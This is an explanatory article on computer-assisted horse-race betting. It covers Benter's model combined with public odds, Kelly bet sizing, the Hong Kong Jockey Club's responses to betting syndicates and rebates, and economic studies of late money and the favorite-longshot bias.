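Benter's measure is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect foresight. The table's last column converts his figures into the average chance (strictly, the geometric mean) that each forecast would give the eventual winner if every race had 12 runners.

| Forecast | R² | Average chance given to the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 0 | 8.3% |
| Public odds | 0.1218 | 11.3% |
| Benter's model | 0.1245 | 11.4% |
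| Combined | 0.1396 | 11.8% |

Combining the model with the public's odds raised R² by 0.0178. In a 12-horse race, that means giving the winner about 4.5% more probability than the public did, for instance 11.8% instead of 11.3%. This gain is much smaller than the takeout, so a team that bet on every horse would still lose. A team profits by betting only when its estimates differ greatly from the public's. Benter found that the gain in R² predicted profits in his betting simulations better than the model's accuracy alone did.

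He illustrated this with two forecasts that were almost equally accurate. A nine-variable logit model had an R² of 0.1016, and a forecast made by adding up the selections of about 48 newspaper tipsters had an R² of 0.1014. The public odds had an R² of 0.1237 on the same 2,313 races, from September 1988 to June 1993. Adding the model to the odds raised the figure to 0.1327, but adding the tipsters raised it only to 0.1239, because the odds already reflected almost everything the tipsters knew.

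Benter told Bloomberg Businessweek that using the public odds was his most important innovation. Using them gives a team another reason to bet late, because the odds become better evidence of which horse will win as more money arrives.

### From winners to finishing orders

To bet on exactas and other exotic bets, a team needs the chance of each order of finish. The simplest method, which the statistician David Harville proposed in 1973, takes the winner out and rescales the other horses' chances. The probability that *i* finishes first and *j* second is then

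*cᵢ* × *cⱼ* ÷ (1 − *cᵢ*)

For horse A first and C second, the formula gives 44.1% × 18.2% ÷ 55.9%, or about 14.3%. But it overestimates how often losing favorites come second or third, as Ziemba and MacLean note in *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing*. A likely reason is that a strong horse usually loses because something has gone wrong, and it may well then finish far back.

Benter corrected the bias by raising each remaining horse's chance to a power below 1 before rescaling, which moves the chances closer together. His exponents were 0.81 for second place and 0.65 for third. With this correction, the chance of A–C rises from 14.3% to 15.7%. Lo and Bacon-Shone use the same form to approximate more complicated models of running times.

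Evidence on whether such corrections make money is mixed. According to Lo and Bacon-Shone, *The Application of Ranking Probability Models to Racetrack Betting* (Lo, Bacon-Shone and Busche, 1995) found that they improved long-term returns at some tracks, but Harville's formula did slightly better in an earlier study of a small data set.

The example also shows why exotic pools attracted the syndicates. Suppose the public's exacta bets follow its win odds and Harville's formula, so that A–C has 10.8% of the exacta pool. With a 17% takeout, a winning $1 bet on A–C pays $7.71. The true chance of A–C is 15.7%, so the bet returns $1.21 on average, compared with $1.05 for a win bet on A. The exacta lets the team profit from two of the public's mistakes, underrating A and overrating B, while paying the takeout once. Most exotic bets have a higher takeout, which reduces this gain.

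### How much to bet

Benter sized his bets with a rule from John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs who in 1956 studied a gambler with a private wire carrying fairly reliable racing tips. A gambler who bets too little wastes the information, and one who bets too much eventually goes broke even though the tips are good. Kelly showed that the bankroll grows fastest in the long run if the gambler bets the fraction

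(*b* × *c* − (1 − *c*)) ÷ *b*

where *c* is the chance of winning and *b* is the profit per dollar on a winning bet. In words, the bet is the advantage divided by the odds. For horse A, that is 0.045 ÷ 1.37, or 3.3% of the bankroll.

Someone who trusted the uncombined model would calculate an advantage of 0.186 and bet 13.5% of their bankroll. If the true chance is 44.1%, each of these bets has a positive expected profit, but the bankroll shrinks by about 0.6% per race in the long run. This happens because losses are a percentage of a bankroll that earlier losses have already reduced. After 100 such races, $1,000 would typically become about $535, compared with $1,078 for the correct stake. Betting twice the Kelly fraction reduces long-run growth to roughly zero, and this bettor is staking about four times the Kelly fraction.

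Even correct Kelly bets are risky. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, simulates a gambler who starts with $1,000 and makes 700 bets, each with a 14% advantage. The table compares the results of 1,000 runs betting the full Kelly amount with those of betting half that amount.

| | Full Kelly | Half Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| Median final bankroll | $17,269 | $8,043 |
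| Lowest final bankroll | $18 | $145 |
| Runs that ended ahead | 870 | 954 |
| Runs that ended above $100,000 | 166 | 1 |

The gamblers in the simulation know their exact advantage, but a real team can only estimate its own. This is a further reason to bet less, and Benter used a conservative fraction of the Kelly amount throughout. Kelly's formula also assumes fixed odds, so the bet it gives is too large for a pool.

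### Documented results and reported winnings

Benter's paper covers five seasons of real betting in Hong Kong. He reported a profit in four of them and a loss of about 20% of his starting capital in the other. Returns improved as the model did. Building the database and finding a first advantage took about five person-years of work, and reaching high profits took another five. He presented the results as a graph of capital growth on a logarithmic scale and gave no dollar amounts.

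Dollar figures come mainly from Bloomberg Businessweek, whose reporter checked Benter's recollections against other interviews, books and court records wherever possible.

| Period | Reported result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1985–86 | Benter and Woods lose $120,000 of $150,000 | Magazine's account |
| 1988–89 | Benter wins $600,000 | His recollection |
| 1989–90 | Benter loses a little | Magazine's account |
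| 1990–91 | Benter wins about $3 million | His statement |
| 1994–95 | Woods wins $10 million | Magazine's account |
| 1996–97 | Benter's team is up more than $50 million | Magazine's account |
| Whole career | Benter's operations make close to $1 billion | His estimate, including partners' shares |

The paper and the interviews agree on the general pattern, including a losing season early on. Neither is audited, and both depend largely on Benter. The evidence for Woods's wealth comes from a separate source, a former Hong Kong policeman who knew him and wrote that he left A$939 million when he died in 2008. William Ziemba, the finance professor behind the Kelly simulation, estimated that a top team could win $100 million in a good season. Bloomberg Businessweek and UBC News' *American gambler unlocked secret to Hong Kong horse racing* (2018) both repeat his estimate without the calculation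 behind it.

These sums are large for a gambler but small compared with the pools. If Benter's team won $50 million in a year when Hong Kong bet $10 billion, it took half a cent of each dollar bet. Other bettors lost somewhat more than that because they also covered the takeout on the team's bets.

Even a single famous bet can be hard to verify. In November 2001, a Hong Kong Triple Trio jackpot of about $16 million went unclaimed. The Triple Trio, a bet on the first three horses in each of three races, has more than 10 million possible combinations. Benter says he bought 51,381 of them for HK$1.6 million, won, and locked the tickets in a safe because he thought collecting would be unsporting, but Woods never believed him.

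### Failures and secrecy

Luck is a poor explanation for Benter's record. A bettor with no skill who made 5,000 one-dollar bets on horses with a one-in-five chance of winning, at a payout of $4.15, would lose $850 on average. The standard deviation is about $117, so he would almost never finish ahead. Returns on exotic bets vary more, but a bettor with no advantage would still be very unlikely to win in four seasons out of five.

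The record is much weaker evidence of someone else's chances of success with the method. Losing teams have no reason to publish, and the five years of results in Benter's paper begin in 1988, two years after his worst season, when he and Woods lost 80% of their money using an earlier version of the same program. He also spent three summers in the early 1990s on a similar model for baseball betting and only broke even.

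NYC Data Science Academy's *In the Money* is a rare published account of failure. It describes a class project in which students built a model for RaceQuant, a syndicate that bets on Hong Kong races. They sized simulated bets by the Kelly formula and had nothing left after 69 races. In theory, a Kelly bettor never stakes the whole bankroll, so the model probably far overestimated its picks' chances of winning. The students' suggested improvements included the multinomial logit, the method Bolton and Chapman had used in 1986. No comparable account exists of a professional team that lost real money and closed.

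There is just as little information about current methods. In 2018 Benter was still adjusting his model, and his most recent work was on how much a horse improves after moving to a new trainer. Another student project for RaceQuant, described in NYC Data Science Academy's *Predicting Horse Racing Outcomes*, tested whether an expert's observations of horses in the paddock before a race would improve the predictions. The syndicate asked for models whose workings it could inspect, so the students used logistic regression instead of a more opaque machine-learning method.

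Academics have continued to find information that the odds miss. *Costing the impact of duration misperception in market prices* (2017) covers 4,736 races and models the time since a horse's last win with survival analysis, a technique for data on how long something takes to happen. It adds the result to a logit model like Benter's and finds that the public does not fully allow for this factor. Modern machine-learning tools could search for such patterns much faster than Benter did by trial and error. The teams that now bet in American pools presumably use them, but none has described its model or results publicly in nearly as much detail as Benter did.

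Some profitable betting may not need a model of the horses. In 2004 Ziemba and a partner, John Swetye, used a formula that estimates each horse's chances from the win pool and looks for underpriced bets in the pools for finishing in the first two or three. According to Ziemba and MacLean, the partners started with $5,000 and bet $1.5 million in total by reusing their money. They lost 7% on the bets but received an average rebate of 9%, which left them $30,000 ahead.

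A method also becomes less valuable as others copy it. Benter said that a market has a golden age when there are few computer players and the one with the best system has a huge advantage. He said competition was eroding profits in Hong Kong by the late 1990s, just as his American betting took off. Rival teams' bets affect the odds, so the "public" forecast that a new model has to improve on now includes other models' forecasts. Benter still bets, and told Bloomberg Businessweek that he is amazed he can win when he sees the odds move in the last seconds as all the computer players bet at once.

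## How the Hong Kong Jockey Club responded

Benter and Woods won their money from other customers of the Hong Kong Jockey Club, a non-profit and the only organization that may legally take bets on races in the city. The Club also stages the races, runs the pools and keeps the betting accounts, so it can make decisions alone that American tracks, tote companies and betting sites have to negotiate with one another. By 2002, 1.1 million of Hong Kong's seven million people could bet by phone or computer through their own accounts (Privman, 2002, *Where horse betting is king*). The Club first tried to shut the syndicates out, and nine years later it began paying heavy bettors for their business.

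### The 1997 suspensions

In the spring of 1997, Benter's team won a large Triple Trio jackpot. The Club usually put such winners in front of television cameras, but it gave this one no publicity. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, its managers feared that ordinary customers would stop betting if they learned that foreigners with computers were taking millions out of the pools. On June 14, one of Benter's staff phoned the betting line and learned that the Club had suspended the account. Woods also lost access to phone betting. The Club said it had acted to "protect the interests of the general betting public".

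John Schreck, the Club's chief steward at around that time, confirmed part of this account in the Queensland Bridge Association's obituary, *Alan Woods* (2008). He recalled that the Club had closed Woods's account, which he called "a silly policy". He gave no date, and the day and the Club's stated reason come only from the magazine. The Club was worried about who was losing the money. Schreck's job was to keep the races honest, and he saw no threat from the syndicates because their statistics were useful only if the races were clean.

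The ban covered phone betting only. That autumn Benter rented a ground-floor hotel room across from a betting shop. About 15 minutes before a race, laptops in the room received bets from his office, and a printer marked them on blank betting slips. He then carried about 80 slips and a HK$1 million voucher (about US$128,000) to the shop and fed them into a terminal until betting closed. Other teams he hired did the same around the city. Woods sent people to the track with bags of cash, which Schreck also remembered.

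According to the magazine, this was almost as profitable as phone betting. It probably made Benter's model somewhat less accurate, since the model had to work from odds about 15 minutes old. Although the Club controlled every legal betting channel, it could not keep out a customer who was willing to pay cash.

Hong Kong's tax authority had more effect on Woods. Gambling winnings were exempt from tax but company profits were not, and officials began to ask whether his syndicate was really a company. When they wanted a list of his investors, he left for the Philippines.

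The Club lifted the phone ban without warning in late 2001 and began to accept bets over the internet, according to Bloomberg Businessweek. Privman's count of computer accounts a year later is consistent with the start of internet betting, but the magazine is the only source for the lifting of the ban. At another time the Club ended its overseas phone accounts, most of them in Australasia and India, by requiring proof of residence in Hong Kong. The South China Morning Post's *Jockey Club's silence speaks volumes* reported that the Club would not give an official reason, so the change may have had nothing to do with computer betting.

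### Data and colored odds boards

As more syndicates formed, the Club began publishing large amounts of technical data and analysis on its website. It also color-coded the odds boards at both racecourses to mark big swings in the money on a horse and so reveal which horses the syndicates were backing. Bloomberg Businessweek gives no date for either step but places both around the time Benter moved back to the United States. It is the only source for the color-coded boards. The Club's chief executive, Winfried Engelbrecht-Bresges, supported the account of the data in an April 2026 interview in TTR AusNZ's *Hong Kong's $9 billion investment to target illegal betting*, describing full information for customers as central to what the Club offers.

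Free data made research easier for everybody. In the 1980s Woods and Benter spent nine months typing in a database, most of which a newcomer could now download. As Grossman and Stiglitz would predict, the number of computer bettors kept growing. Free data does little for people who bet for fun and never look at it.

The colored boards could help such people directly by letting them copy the syndicates. In the earlier example, a team bets $3,200 on an underpriced horse in a $100,000 pool and expects to make $387. If the public notices and adds $2,000 on the same horse, the team's expected profit falls to $166, and the followers expect to make $104 between them. The team can defend itself by betting too late for anyone to react, so the boards work only against early bets.

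### Why turnover fell

Racing turnover fell 32%, from HK$92.4 billion in the 1996–97 season to HK$62.7 billion in 2004–05. Betting duty, the government's share, fell from HK$12.3 billion to HK$8.4 billion. In the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Proposed Reforms to the Duty System for Horse Race Betting* (2006), the government reported that the Club partly blamed a weak economy, but mostly blamed illegal and offshore bookmakers. Illegal bookmakers paid no duty and staged no races, so they could offer credit and better odds. In a January 2005 survey for the Club, about 13% of people who bet on Hong Kong races had also used illegal or offshore bookmakers, and about 60% of that group had received a discount of 8% to 10%.

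The Club estimated, on thin evidence, that illegal race betting came to HK$50–60 billion a year, nearly as much as its own turnover. According to the Legislative Council Secretariat's *Reforms to the betting duty system for horse race betting* (2006), police had seized HK$17 million in cash and slips from racing bookmakers over three years, plus HK$21 million from bookmakers who took both racing and football bets. If each seizure represents one day's business and bookmakers work 200 to 250 days a year, as the Club assumed, these raids account for only HK$1–3 billion a year. The rest of the estimate depended on how many bookmakers the police had missed.

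Two legislators, Andrew Cheng and James To, instead argued that customers had moved to football betting, which the government had legalized in 2003. They pointed out that the combined turnover of racing, football and lotteries had risen. Officials replied that racing turnover had already fallen by about 23% in the six years before legalization and that the rate of decline was much the same afterward. But their own figures show a decline of roughly 4% a year before 2003 and 6% a year in the two seasons after it. Legal football betting probably sped up a decline that had already begun.

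The government's brief does not mention computer syndicates as a cause. Their effect was probably small. According to the Queensland Bridge Association obituary, the Woods syndicate accounted for about 2% of annual turnover, and Schreck did not think this was an exaggeration. If the syndicate broke even on its bets, it would have cost other bettors less than half a cent per dollar they bet. Five syndicates of that size and skill would have cost them about 1.9 cents per dollar, much less than the discount an illegal bookmaker could offer.

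### The 2006 tax reform and the rebates

Before 2006, the government taxed turnover. The Club deducted 17.5% from simple bets such as win and place, paid 12 percentage points of that in duty and kept 5.5. On more complicated bets it deducted 25% and kept 5 points. Giving customers a discount did not reduce the duty, so the discount had to come out of the Club's share, which also had to cover operating costs of 3.2% of turnover.

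The reform taxed net stake receipts instead, meaning the money bet minus the money paid out. The rate was 72.5% on the first HK$11 billion of receipts in a year and rose in steps to 75% above HK$15 billion. In return, the Club guaranteed at least HK$8 billion a year in duty on local bets for three years. The table shows what the Club kept from a HK$100 win bet under each system, using the 72.5% rate.

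| Deducted from the bet | Club's share, old tax | Club's share, new tax |
|---|---|---|
| HK$17.50 | HK$5.50 | HK$4.81 |
| HK$12.00 | nothing | HK$3.30 |
| HK$9.50 | loss of HK$2.50 | HK$2.61 |

Under the new tax, the government bore nearly three quarters of the cost of a price cut. The Club could therefore afford to lower its price for customers who might otherwise leave, as long as a rebate counted as money paid out. The first proposal, in May 2005, did not include rebates, but the Club later asked for them, partly to make the HK$8 billion guarantee easier to meet.

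A government announcement, *New race betting regime licensed* (2006), set out the terms of the rebate. From the start of the 2006–07 season, the Club refunded 10% of any losing bet or ticket of HK$10,000 or more. The rebate covered the win and place pools and two pools on pairs of horses, for local races only. The Independent's *Happy Valley* also reported a refund of HK$1,000 on a losing HK$10,000 bet, and both sources said the rebate was aimed at illegal bookmakers.

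The rebate is worth more on outsiders because only losing bets qualify. On a horse with a 20% chance of winning, it averages 8% of the stake and cuts a 17.5% takeout to 9.5%. On a horse with a 5% chance, it averages 9.5%. A large bettor who backs horses with a 20% chance can break even if the bets return 92% of the money staked, while someone betting HK$100 on the same horses gets no rebate and needs 100%. The South China Morning Post reported that the Australian bettor Zeljko Ranogajec, who started out with Benter and Woods, used similar offers from operators in many countries. In its example, someone bets $100 million, aims to lose $5 million before the rebate and finishes $5 million ahead after it.

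The rebate was available to rich amateurs and computer syndicates alike. The Club had closed syndicate accounts in 1997 because the syndicates won too much from the public, but in 2006 it began helping any wealthy bettor to bet more.

Turnover rose 4.7%, or roughly HK$3 billion, in the first season, after nine years of decline. The Club had forecast that reform would gradually win back HK$20–25 billion from illegal bookmakers. A South China Morning Post columnist thought turnover would have fallen by another 3% to 5% without the change, but wanted the discount extended to people who could not buy HK$10,000 tickets.

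### The pools today

Turnover rose 3.2% to HK$143.3 billion in the 2025–26 season, according to RTHK's *HKJC's betting turnover up 3pc on racing tourism boom* (2026). This included HK$34.4 billion in commingled bets, which operators abroad accept and send into Hong Kong's pools. The Club's press release, carried in TrueNicks' *Hong Kong Jockey Club Reports Increased Handle* (2026), also lists HK$16.2 billion bet on races overseas. Subtracting that leaves HK$127.1 billion bet on Hong Kong races, about 27% of it from abroad. The Straight reported the Club's own figure for the previous season as 25.3%.

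Much of the recovery came from overseas money. Without it, betting on Hong Kong races was about HK$92.7 billion, almost exactly the 1996–97 total and worth far less after 29 years of inflation. In September 2026 the Club was investigating why local turnover had fallen at five of the new season's first six meetings, according to *Hong Kong Jockey Club Investigates Turnover Decline in New Season* (2026).

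The Club's season results do not show what share of the money bet comes from professional teams. The 2% estimate for Woods is almost 20 years old and covers only one syndicate, so nobody outside the Club can compare Hong Kong's share with the 30% figure for North America.

### Charging more for late bets

By April 2026, New York's racetracks had limited computer betting in the last minute before a race. In an interview that month, Engelbrecht-Bresges sympathized with their aim but said he preferred incentives to a ban. He would still allow bets in the closing seconds but charge a higher takeout on them.

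In the earlier $100,000 pool with its 16% takeout, for example, the higher rate might apply only to the team's late bet, while people who bet earlier would be paid at the normal rate.

| Takeout on late bets | Team's most profitable bet | Team's expected profit | Payout per dollar to earlier backers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | $3,200 | $387 | $3.74 |
| 20% | $2,480 | $233 | $3.83 |
| 25% | $1,550 | $93 | $3.96 |

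The surcharge shrinks the late odds change without eliminating it, and the track collects the extra takeout. The team would stop betting on this horse altogether only if the late rate reached one third. The team might also bet earlier to avoid the surcharge, so the public would see its money on the boards in time to react.

But a surcharge on late bets would also hit ordinary customers. Engelbrecht-Bresges said 90% of them "bet later and later" too. A rebate on the same ticket could cancel much of the surcharge for the largest bettors, whom the surcharge is meant to deter.

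He did not announce a date for higher late takeout. The Club already limits the rate of incoming bets, though he gave no details. It is also in the early stages of designing a cash-out, which would let a customer sell a pool ticket back before the race at a price taken from option-pricing models. Customers would then have a reason to bet sooner, because they could take a profit if the odds on their horse shortened.

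### What depends on the monopoly

As the only legal operator, the Club can see everything an account holder bets on racing, football and the lottery. A Club manager explains in the World Lottery Association's *How anti money laundering works in Hong Kong's legal betting system* that each person may have only one account, tied to a Hong Kong bank account in the same name, and that corporate accounts and syndicates are banned. These rules are meant to stop money laundering, so an individual with a good model may still bet. American tracks receive much of their money through other companies' betting sites, so they can't see all of a customer's bets in this way.

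The Club's monopoly gives it less control than this suggests. Benter got around the phone ban with cash, and competition from illegal bookmakers pushed the Club into offering rebates. The one-account rule also applies only in Hong Kong. More than 60 partners in 26 countries and jurisdictions take bets on Hong Kong races from their own customers, and a team that cannot open an account with the Club could presumably bet through one of them.

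The size of the betting pools may matter more. Betting on Hong Kong races averaged about HK$147 million per race in 2025–26, or nearly $19 million. At that rate, 41 races, or a little over four meetings, draw as much betting as all US racing did in September 2026. A given bet moves the odds far less in pools that large. The Club credits much of its recent growth to fuller fields, which give customers more horses and combinations to bet on. Since it runs all the racing in the city, it doesn't have to compete with other tracks for horses.

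The Club also has less reason to favor the teams over the public. It has no shareholders, and in 2025–26 it paid HK$29.3 billion in duty and profits tax and approved HK$8.6 billion in donations, according to *HKJC delivers outstanding results both on and off the track* (Cox, 2026). Santa Anita's parent company, by contrast, also owns Elite, which earns its money from the teams' betting volume. But the Club still needs turnover to fund its taxes and donations, and its rebates go to the biggest bettors.

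An American track would not need a monopoly to publish free data and mark sudden odds moves. Charging a different rate for late bets would be harder to copy, because every outlet that sends bets into the pool would have to record when the customer placed each bet and apply the right rate. The Club would face the same problem with the quarter of its betting money that comes from abroad.

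## What odds data show about late money

If skilled bettors wait until the end to bet, as the economists' models imply, a horse whose odds fall late should win more often than a horse with the same final odds that didn't fall late. Economists have tested this with recorded odds and race results from Japan, the United States and Australia.

### Japanese win pools, 2004–2023

The largest test uses more than 63,000 races run by the Japan Racing Association, with about 14 horses in each. In *Are Final Market Prices Sufficient for Information Aggregation?*, the economists Hanyu, Ishii, Otani and Teramoto tracked the win odds at roughly five-minute intervals. In a typical race, bettors had placed a quarter of the money by 20 minutes before the start and placed nearly half in the last five minutes.

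For each horse, the economists calculated the return on a one-yen bet, which is the payout if the horse won and zero if it lost. They then fitted this equation:

return = α + β × final odds + δ × late change + γ × (final odds × late change) + controls

The late change is the percentage change in a horse's odds from five minutes before the start to the close. The controls include the year, the track, the jockey and the horse's age. Japanese odds include the stake, so a winning 1-yen bet at odds of 8 returns 8 yen in total. The takeout is 20%, so if the final odds reflected everything anyone knew and bettors cared only about average returns, every horse would return an average of 0.80 yen per yen bet, and β, δ and γ would all be zero.

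Without the late change in the equation, β was −0.0014, so each extra point of odds lowered the average return on a ¥100 bet by about ¥0.14. This is the usual favorite-longshot bias. The estimate of δ was −0.339 (standard error 0.039). So of two horses with the same final odds, one whose odds had dropped 10% in the last five minutes returned about ¥3.4 more per ¥100 than one whose odds had not moved. At the median final odds of 25.5, that is about 14 times the effect of a 10% difference in final odds. γ was close to zero, so the late change mattered about as much for favorites as for outsiders.

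The effect weakens as the window gets longer.

| Period over which the odds changed | Coefficient | Standard error | Extra return per ¥100 after a 10% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 5 minutes | −0.339 | 0.039 | ¥3.4 |
| Last 10 minutes | −0.156 | 0.029 | ¥1.6 |
| Last 15 minutes | −0.095 | 0.025 | ¥0.9 |
| Last 20 minutes | −0.062 | 0.021 | ¥0.6 |

Earlier odds moves alone did not help in finding winners. When the economists sorted horses by whether their odds rose or fell in each five-minute interval between 30 and 5 minutes before the start, the two groups had similar returns. In a regression that included several intervals at once, however, horses whose odds fell between 20 and 5 minutes before the start did somewhat worse than others with the same final odds. The best returns came from horses whose odds rose and then fell. At final odds of 20, a horse whose odds rose 10% and then fell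 10% returned about 8 points more than one whose odds fell 10% in both intervals.

For about two-thirds of the horses, the economists also had odds from two minutes before the start. A 10% fall in the odds between five and two minutes before the start was associated with an extra ¥3.5 per ¥100 bet, and a 10% fall in the last two minutes with an extra ¥14.7. The margin of error on the second figure runs from about ¥1 to ¥28, so the two effects could be the same size.

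Nobody could have used these results to win, because bettors can't see how far the odds fell in the last five minutes until betting has closed. Even if they could, the bets would usually have lost money. For a horse at final odds of 20, the simplest version of the regression implies a return of about ¥86 per ¥100 bet if the odds had fallen 10% late, and ¥82 if they hadn't moved. The odds would have had to fall by about half for a bet on the horse to break even.

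The economists also compared late and early money as if each came from one large bettor. Suppose half of the pool arrives in the last five minutes, and the winner's share of the pool rises from 10% to 14%. Late bettors must have put 18% of their money on the winner. The winner pays ¥5.71 per yen, so late bettors as a group get back ¥1.03 per yen bet and early bettors get back ¥0.57. By this method, late bettors as a group made a profit in 5.4% of races and early bettors in 3.9%. The share of late money bet on the winner was larger than the share of early money in about 52% of races, and smaller in about 45%. Over so many races, this is a real but small advantage, and most late bettors lost on most days.

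### What "informed" means here

Hanyu and colleagues attribute the pattern to informed bettors who wait. They had no records of individual bets, so they inferred this from how well the late money did. The late bettors could be computer teams, stable insiders or careful amateurs, and they might have no private information about the horses. Someone with only a decent model and access to the current odds could also produce the rise-then-fall pattern by waiting until a horse's odds are longer than its chances justify and then backing it.

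The economists also tested their explanation on wet tracks, where private information about a horse should be less reliable. The favorite-longshot bias was weaker there, as their model predicts. Late odds changes also seemed to predict less, but the estimates were too noisy to be sure. Their explanation fits less well with races where an unusually large share of the money came in the last five minutes. In those races, the late change was only about half as informative as in others. If late money were mostly informed, a larger share of it should have made the change more informative. The economists suggest that heavy late betting includes many people with weak opinions who would otherwise have stayed out. That is plausible, and it means that late betting is not a reliable sign of informed betting.

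### The same pattern before computer teams

Late money predicted race results well even before computer teams existed. According to *Late Money and Betting Market Efficiency* (Gramm, McKinney and Parker, 2019), Asch, Malkiel and Quandt calculated in 1982 what the odds would have been if only the late bettors had bet. These odds predicted the order of finish at least as well as the final odds did. Bill Benter began betting in Hong Kong three years later.

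*The effect of late money on betting market efficiency* (Gramm and McKinney, 2009) found that almost 40% of the money bet on 1,644 US races from 2003 and 2005 arrived in the last minute. This money was the best single predictor of a horse's chance of finishing first, in the first two or in the first three.

With Parker, they repeated the exercise on all 14,854 Australian thoroughbred races of 2006. They compared each horse's share of the pool at the last odds update before the start with its share after the final count. The table shows how often horses at five positions in the betting won, and how often the odds implied they would.

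| Position in the betting | Actually won | Implied by last displayed odds | Implied by final odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorite | 32.6% | 29.7% | 31.5% |
| 2nd | 19.6% | 18.2% | 19.4% |
| 5th | 7.3% | 8.2% | 7.8% |
| 8th | 3.2% | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| 10th | 1.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |

The final odds were more accurate than the earlier odds at nine of the ten positions in the betting order. They were still off by a statistically significant amount at five, so the late money reduced the favorite-longshot bias without removing it. At the final odds, bets on favorites lost about 12 cents on the dollar and bets on tenth choices lost about 34 cents.

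In the same table, the favorite paid on average roughly 6% less than its last displayed odds indicated, and the tenth choice paid over a quarter more. Bets on horses that were about to attract late money looked good at the displayed odds but lost money on average at the final odds.

### Has the favorite-longshot bias shrunk?

If computer teams correct the public's mistakes, the bias should have faded as the teams grew. None of these studies follows the same tracks from before the teams arrived to the present, so the best available evidence is whether the bias is still there. *Parallax and Tax* (Green, Lee and Rothschild, 2019) found that it was. On average, a bet on an American horse returned 85 cents on the dollar at even money and 63 cents at 30–1. By then, computer teams had been betting in American pools for well over a decade.

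Green and colleagues also found that the bias varied a great deal by track and was absent at some. They trace this to the morning line, a forecast of the final odds that American tracks publish before betting opens. At many tracks the forecasts are too cautious. Horses with a morning line of 30–1 had final odds longer than 50–1 on average, and those at even money ended up around 1–2. Casual bettors who believe the morning line see a horse at 50–1 that was forecast at 30–1 and think it is a bargain. There was no bias at tracks where the morning line was accurate.

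In their model, skilled bettors then arrive late and back the favorites. They stop while the favorites are still a little underbet, because they too pay some takeout. The track profits from both groups, and Green and colleagues estimate that a misleading morning line can raise a track's betting income by as much as 25%. A biased forecast need not be deliberate, though. As support, they also cite older studies that found no bias in Hong Kong, Japan or New Zealand, where tracks publish no morning-line odds. But the much larger Japanese data set does contain a bias, so a morning line can't be the only cause of the bias.

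### Who bets in the last minute

American tracks can see which accounts belong to computer teams, so their figures can partly show who places the late bets, which odds data can't. In the Santa Anita audit that Elite Turf Club disclosed, the teams bet about 17% of the win-pool money but 43% of the money that arrived in the last minute. The track, which is Elite's sister company, picked the races at random, but Elite's letter doesn't give their number or dates.

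Elite concluded that since the teams supplied 43% of the late money, other bettors must be responsible for the other 57% of the late odds changes. This doesn't follow, because late money moves the odds only if it is spread over the horses differently from the money already in the pool. Suppose a horse has 10% of a $60,000 pool, and another $40,000 arrives in the last minute. Retail bettors supply $22,800 of it and put 10% of that on the horse. The teams supply $17,200 and put 30% of that on the horse. The horse's share of the pool rises to 13.4%, and with a 16% takeout its payout on a $1 bet drops from $8.40 to $6.25. The teams caused the whole change with 43% of the late money. In a real race, retail bettors also change their minds late, so the teams' share of the odds changes could be above or below 43%.

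The races in which the teams lost every bet are less reassuring than they seem, because a team that backs one horse with a 30% chance in each race loses its whole stake in about 70% of races, even if the payouts are high enough to make the bets very profitable.

The figures contradict the popular idea that betting has moved into the last minute only recently. If the teams bet 17% of the pool and 43% of the last minute's money, the last minute accounted for at most about 40% of the pool (17 ÷ 43). Gramm and McKinney found almost the same share in 2003 and 2005. One track's win pools can't establish a national trend, but Elite's statement that an "ever-increasing percentage" arrives in the last minute or two needs better evidence.

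Elite's president, Scott Daruty, gave newer numbers in BloodHorse's *Elite Turf Club President on Computer-Assisted Wagering*. From July 2024 to June 2025, the teams supplied 30% of the money in the last 60 seconds at Santa Anita. Their bets made up only 11.2% of the win pool, which he attributed to the high fee the track charges them on win bets. In autumn 2025, Santa Anita barred the teams from the win pool for the last two minutes of betting, and they bet less than $75,000 in it over the meeting, down from $2.64 million a year earlier. The winner's odds still fell by 10% or more in the last 30 seconds in 15% of races.

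So other people can move the odds late too. However, Daruty did not say how often it happened the year before, and a 10% fall is modest, turning a $14 payout into $12.60. After New York's tracks restricted the teams in 2026, the tracks' operator reported fewer dramatic late swings, according to TrueNicks' *NYRA Seeing Reduced Volatility in Late Odds Changes*.

Outsiders without account data have tried to estimate the teams' share from the money in the last odds update. In *Gramm-McKinney Study Shows Late CAW Activity in NY Pools is Growing*, Gramm and McKinney applied this method to four winter meetings at Aqueduct and concluded that the teams' share had grown sharply in the pools where New York had not restricted them. Thoroughbred Daily News reported NYRA's objection that its switch to a new tote company in the fall of 2023 had changed how the pools update. The objection is serious because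 if each update covers a longer stretch of time, the last one will contain more money even if nobody has changed their betting.

### Two races

Marshall Gramm used tote updates to chart two races in which the winner's odds fell by more than half late in the betting. In the sixth race at Del Mar on July 26, 2025, an ordinary race with an $81,000 purse, Nanci Griffith was 18–1 as the horses loaded into the gate and won at 6–1. In the Churchill Downs Stakes on Kentucky Derby Day 2026, T O Elvis was 12.82–1 about a minute before the start and won at 5.87–1.

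| | Nanci Griffith | T O Elvis |
|---|---|---|
| Odds before the late money | 18–1 | 12.82–1 |
| Final odds | 6–1 | 5.87–1 |
| Share of win pool, before and after | 4.4%, 11.4% | 6.0%, 12.1% |
| Money on the horse before the big update | about $10,000 | about $220,000 |
| Money on the horse in that update | about $25,000 | about $311,000 |
| Payout on a $2 ticket, displayed and actual | about $38, $14.80 | $27.64, $13.74 |

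Thoroughbred Daily News' *Del Mar CAW Change Analysis* gives the Del Mar amounts, which imply that the pool grew from about $230,000 to $310,000 in the last update and that nearly a third of the new money was on one horse. The article also puts the late money at 36% of everything bet on her, but $25,000 out of $35,000 is 71%. Her share of the exacta pool rose from 4.7% to 11.6% at the same time, so whoever bet on her was betting in several pools. Daily Racing Form's *Del Mar clamps down on CAW late wagers* (2025) reports that on the same day Lovesick Blues, who won the track's Bing Crosby Stakes, went from 45–1 at loading to 18–1.

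Over the first seven days of that Del Mar meeting, odds fell late on 40 winners and rose on 30, by Gramm's count in TrueNicks' *Del Mar to Close Win Pools to CAW Two Minutes to Post*, though people remember the winners whose odds collapsed.

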